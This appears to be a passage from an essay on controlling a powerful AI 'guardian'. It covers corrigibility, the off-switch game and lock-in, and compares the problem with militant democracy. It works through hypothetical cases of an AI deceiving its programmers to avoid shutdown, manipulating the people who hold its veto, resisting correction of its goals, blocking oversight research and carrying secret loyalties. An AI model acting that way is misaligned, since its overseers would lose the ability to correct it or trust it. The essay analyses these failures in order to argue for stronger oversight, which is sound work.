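|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, the average rises to 1.75. Running the version 1.0 code without asking loses 1 when her computer has version 2.0 but gains 3 when it has version 1.0.

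Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always leave the decision to the human if it can tell her everything it has observed. But giving her somewhat more information can make the AI defer less. A guardian that kept the details of dangerous discoveries from its overseers would therefore weaken its reason to obey them. Research that let a few trusted people see everything the guardian knew would restore that reason.

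### Building a system that accepts correction

The original off-switch game assumes that the AI wants what is best for the human. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered what would happen if the designers got the goal wrong. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. A corrigible system would do at least four things:

1. It would tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or switch it off.
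2. It would not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It would repair broken safety measures, or at least report them.
4. It would preserve people's ability to correct it, including when it changed itself or built other systems.

A corrigible guardian would have to leave oversight research alone, and any successor that it built would have to do the same.

Making a system uncertain about its goal does not guarantee any of this. The paper imagines an AI that tries to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The AI might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist people's attempts to stop it from drugging them, because it would not accept that satisfaction was the wrong goal. Similarly, a guardian might be open to evidence about which research is dangerous while resisting any suggestion that it had misunderstood what "dangerous"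 means.

Rewarding the system for shutting down when asked is difficult. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 to it, shutting down on command is worth *c*, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. It could cut that chance to 10 per cent by deceiving them, but this would reduce the value of its work by 1.

- If it behaves honestly, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c*.
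- If it deceives them, its expected value is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c*.

Deception is the better choice whenever *c* is below 7.75. But if *c* is too high, the system has a reason to get itself switched off. If it could raise the chance of a shutdown to 90 per cent for the same loss, it would do so whenever *c* was above 10.25. It might deliberately cause harm to alarm its programmers.

Setting *c* at 10 removes both incentives in this example because it makes the system indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. But the system then also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements and called the problem wide open. Researchers have since suggested other approaches. One, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, gives the system incomplete preferences, so that it does not rank some outcomes against each other at all.

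Clark describes a way the guardian could fail even with its off switch intact. A guardian that valued human welfare would have no reason to kill anyone, but it might still manipulate the few people able to overrule it. It could choose what they read or make itself so useful that they never dared to switch it off. Suppose that 1,000 people hold the veto and the guardian adds up the welfare of 8 billion. Even if it counted manipulation as destroying all the welfare of those 1,000 people, the loss would be one eight-millionth of the total. On Clark's assumptions, manipulation would be worthwhile if it improved the guardian's results by more than that fraction.

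This calculation changes if the guardian treats manipulation as forbidden outright, or regards unaccountable rule as a harm to everyone who lives under it. It also changes if the guardian expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, because it would lose that check by disabling them. A guardian that took seriously the chance that it was wrong would have a reason to support oversight research, even if that research might lead to its being replaced.

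### Lock-in and seizures of power

Most of the restrictions in earlier cases weakened because officials left, lawyers sued or wars ended. An AI authority might last much longer. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make it technically possible to preserve an institution's values for millions of years or more. This is called lock-in, because nobody could then change the institution or its values.

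Human institutions drift partly because their members die and successors interpret the rules differently. An AI system need not die, and its operators can store exact copies of it in many places. If one copy's values change through error, the others can detect the difference and restore the original. An institution run by such systems, with enough power to defend itself, could therefore pursue the same aims almost indefinitely. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. People might want some things to last, such as a ban on slavery. But a guardian that could halt research on its replacement would have both the means to lock in its aims and an instrumental reason to do so.

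The guardian might also serve the wrong people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take control of a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that do the same jobs could remove that obstacle. The paper identifies three main dangers, which are AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems built with secret loyalties, and powerful abilities that only a few people can use.

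A guardian could involve all three. A president with sole authority to instruct it could order it to stop research by political opponents or rival states. A secret loyalty would be worse, because the guardian would seem impartial until it acted for whoever it secretly served. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits to look for such loyalties. Those audits are oversight research, so a guardian with a secret loyalty would have a particular reason to stop them.

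This danger also affects who should hold the off switch. If one person holds it, that person could threaten to disable the world's protection or bargain with the guardian. If every major government must agree to use it, a faulty guardian may keep operating while they argue. One compromise would let any of several independent bodies pause the guardian briefly, but require most of them to agree before anyone altered or replaced it.

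### A comparison with militant democracy

Democracies have also had to decide how far they may restrict people who want to abolish them. Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had fled the Nazis, coined the term "militant democracy" in 1937. He argued that fascist movements used free speech, free assembly and elections to gain the power to end all three, and that a democracy that insisted on giving its enemies every legal freedom would help them destroy it. He urged democracies to restrict such movements, even if doing so partly compromised their own principles, and pointed to European countries that had banned political uniforms and private militias.

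His argument has the same weakness as the case for a guardian, since whoever decides which movements threaten democracy can use that power against ordinary opponents. West Germany's 1949 constitution adopted the idea but divided the power. Either chamber of parliament or the federal government can ask for a ban on a party that seeks to abolish the free democratic order. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one, and six of the eight judges on the panel must agree. Until they do, the party can keep competing in elections.

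The court has used this power sparingly. It banned a successor to the Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2003 it ended a case against the far-right National Democratic Party because the security services had informants among the party's leaders, which made it unclear how far the state had influenced the evidence. In a second case, in 2017, the court found that the party wanted to abolish the democratic order but refused to ban it because the party had no realistic prospect of success.

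A similar division of power would suit a guardian. It could request a permanent halt to a line of research, but a human court would decide, and oversight research would continue unless the court stopped it. The court could also require evidence that the research was likely to cause serious harm, as the German judges did in 2017. The informants of 2003 illustrate a danger. If the guardian supplied all the evidence, the judges might be approving its decisions without knowing it. They would need their own investigators, and perhaps AI systems from other developers, to check the guardian's claims.

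The comparison is weakest on speed. The second case against the National Democratic Party took more than three years, while the emergencies Bostrom describes might leave only hours to respond. The guardian could therefore be allowed to halt suspected attacks or weapons work for a few days, after which the halt would lapse unless the court extended it. A mistaken halt that short would do limited damage to most research. This power should not cover oversight research, because a few days might be long enough for a faulty guardian to hide evidence.

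### The five questions applied

Attacks on a guardian could threaten the public directly if people had come to depend on it. Oversight research mainly threatens the guardian's position, and only to the extent that the guardian is faulty or the same tools help attackers. A replacement could threaten the public if it is less safe than the guardian, or mainly the guardian's position if it is safer.

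Without a separate court, the guardian would judge its own case more completely than any earlier authority. It would gather the evidence, make the decision and enforce it, and it might understand the subject better than anyone able to review its decision. Vermeule's argument from expertise would be most persuasive here, but so would the reply that an authority should not benefit from expertise it prevents others from acquiring.

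Earlier restrictions could not stop people elsewhere from making the same discoveries. This made the restrictions less effective, but it also let outsiders expose mistakes and abuses. Academics rediscovered the attack that the NSA had kept secret, and Microsoft's researchers showed that Dual_EC could contain a back door. A guardian with worldwide reach might prevent rediscovery altogether. This would make it far more useful against a black ball, but there might be no independent laboratory left to show when the guardian was wrong.

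Defensive research would continue in most fields, since a guardian has strong reasons to encourage vaccines and disease monitoring. It has less reason to encourage research on repairing the guardian itself, or on defences good enough that people no longer need one. A court could protect both kinds of research by giving researchers the right to continue unless the court ruled against them.

Goertzel's AI Nanny was to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. A date that distant gives little protection, and the system might have to enforce it against itself. A safer design would let the guardian's authority lapse every few years unless people renewed it, and would make its computers stop working without keys held by several independent bodies. Those bodies would also need a tested way to manage without the guardian, or they might renew its authority every time out of fear of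 what would happen without it.
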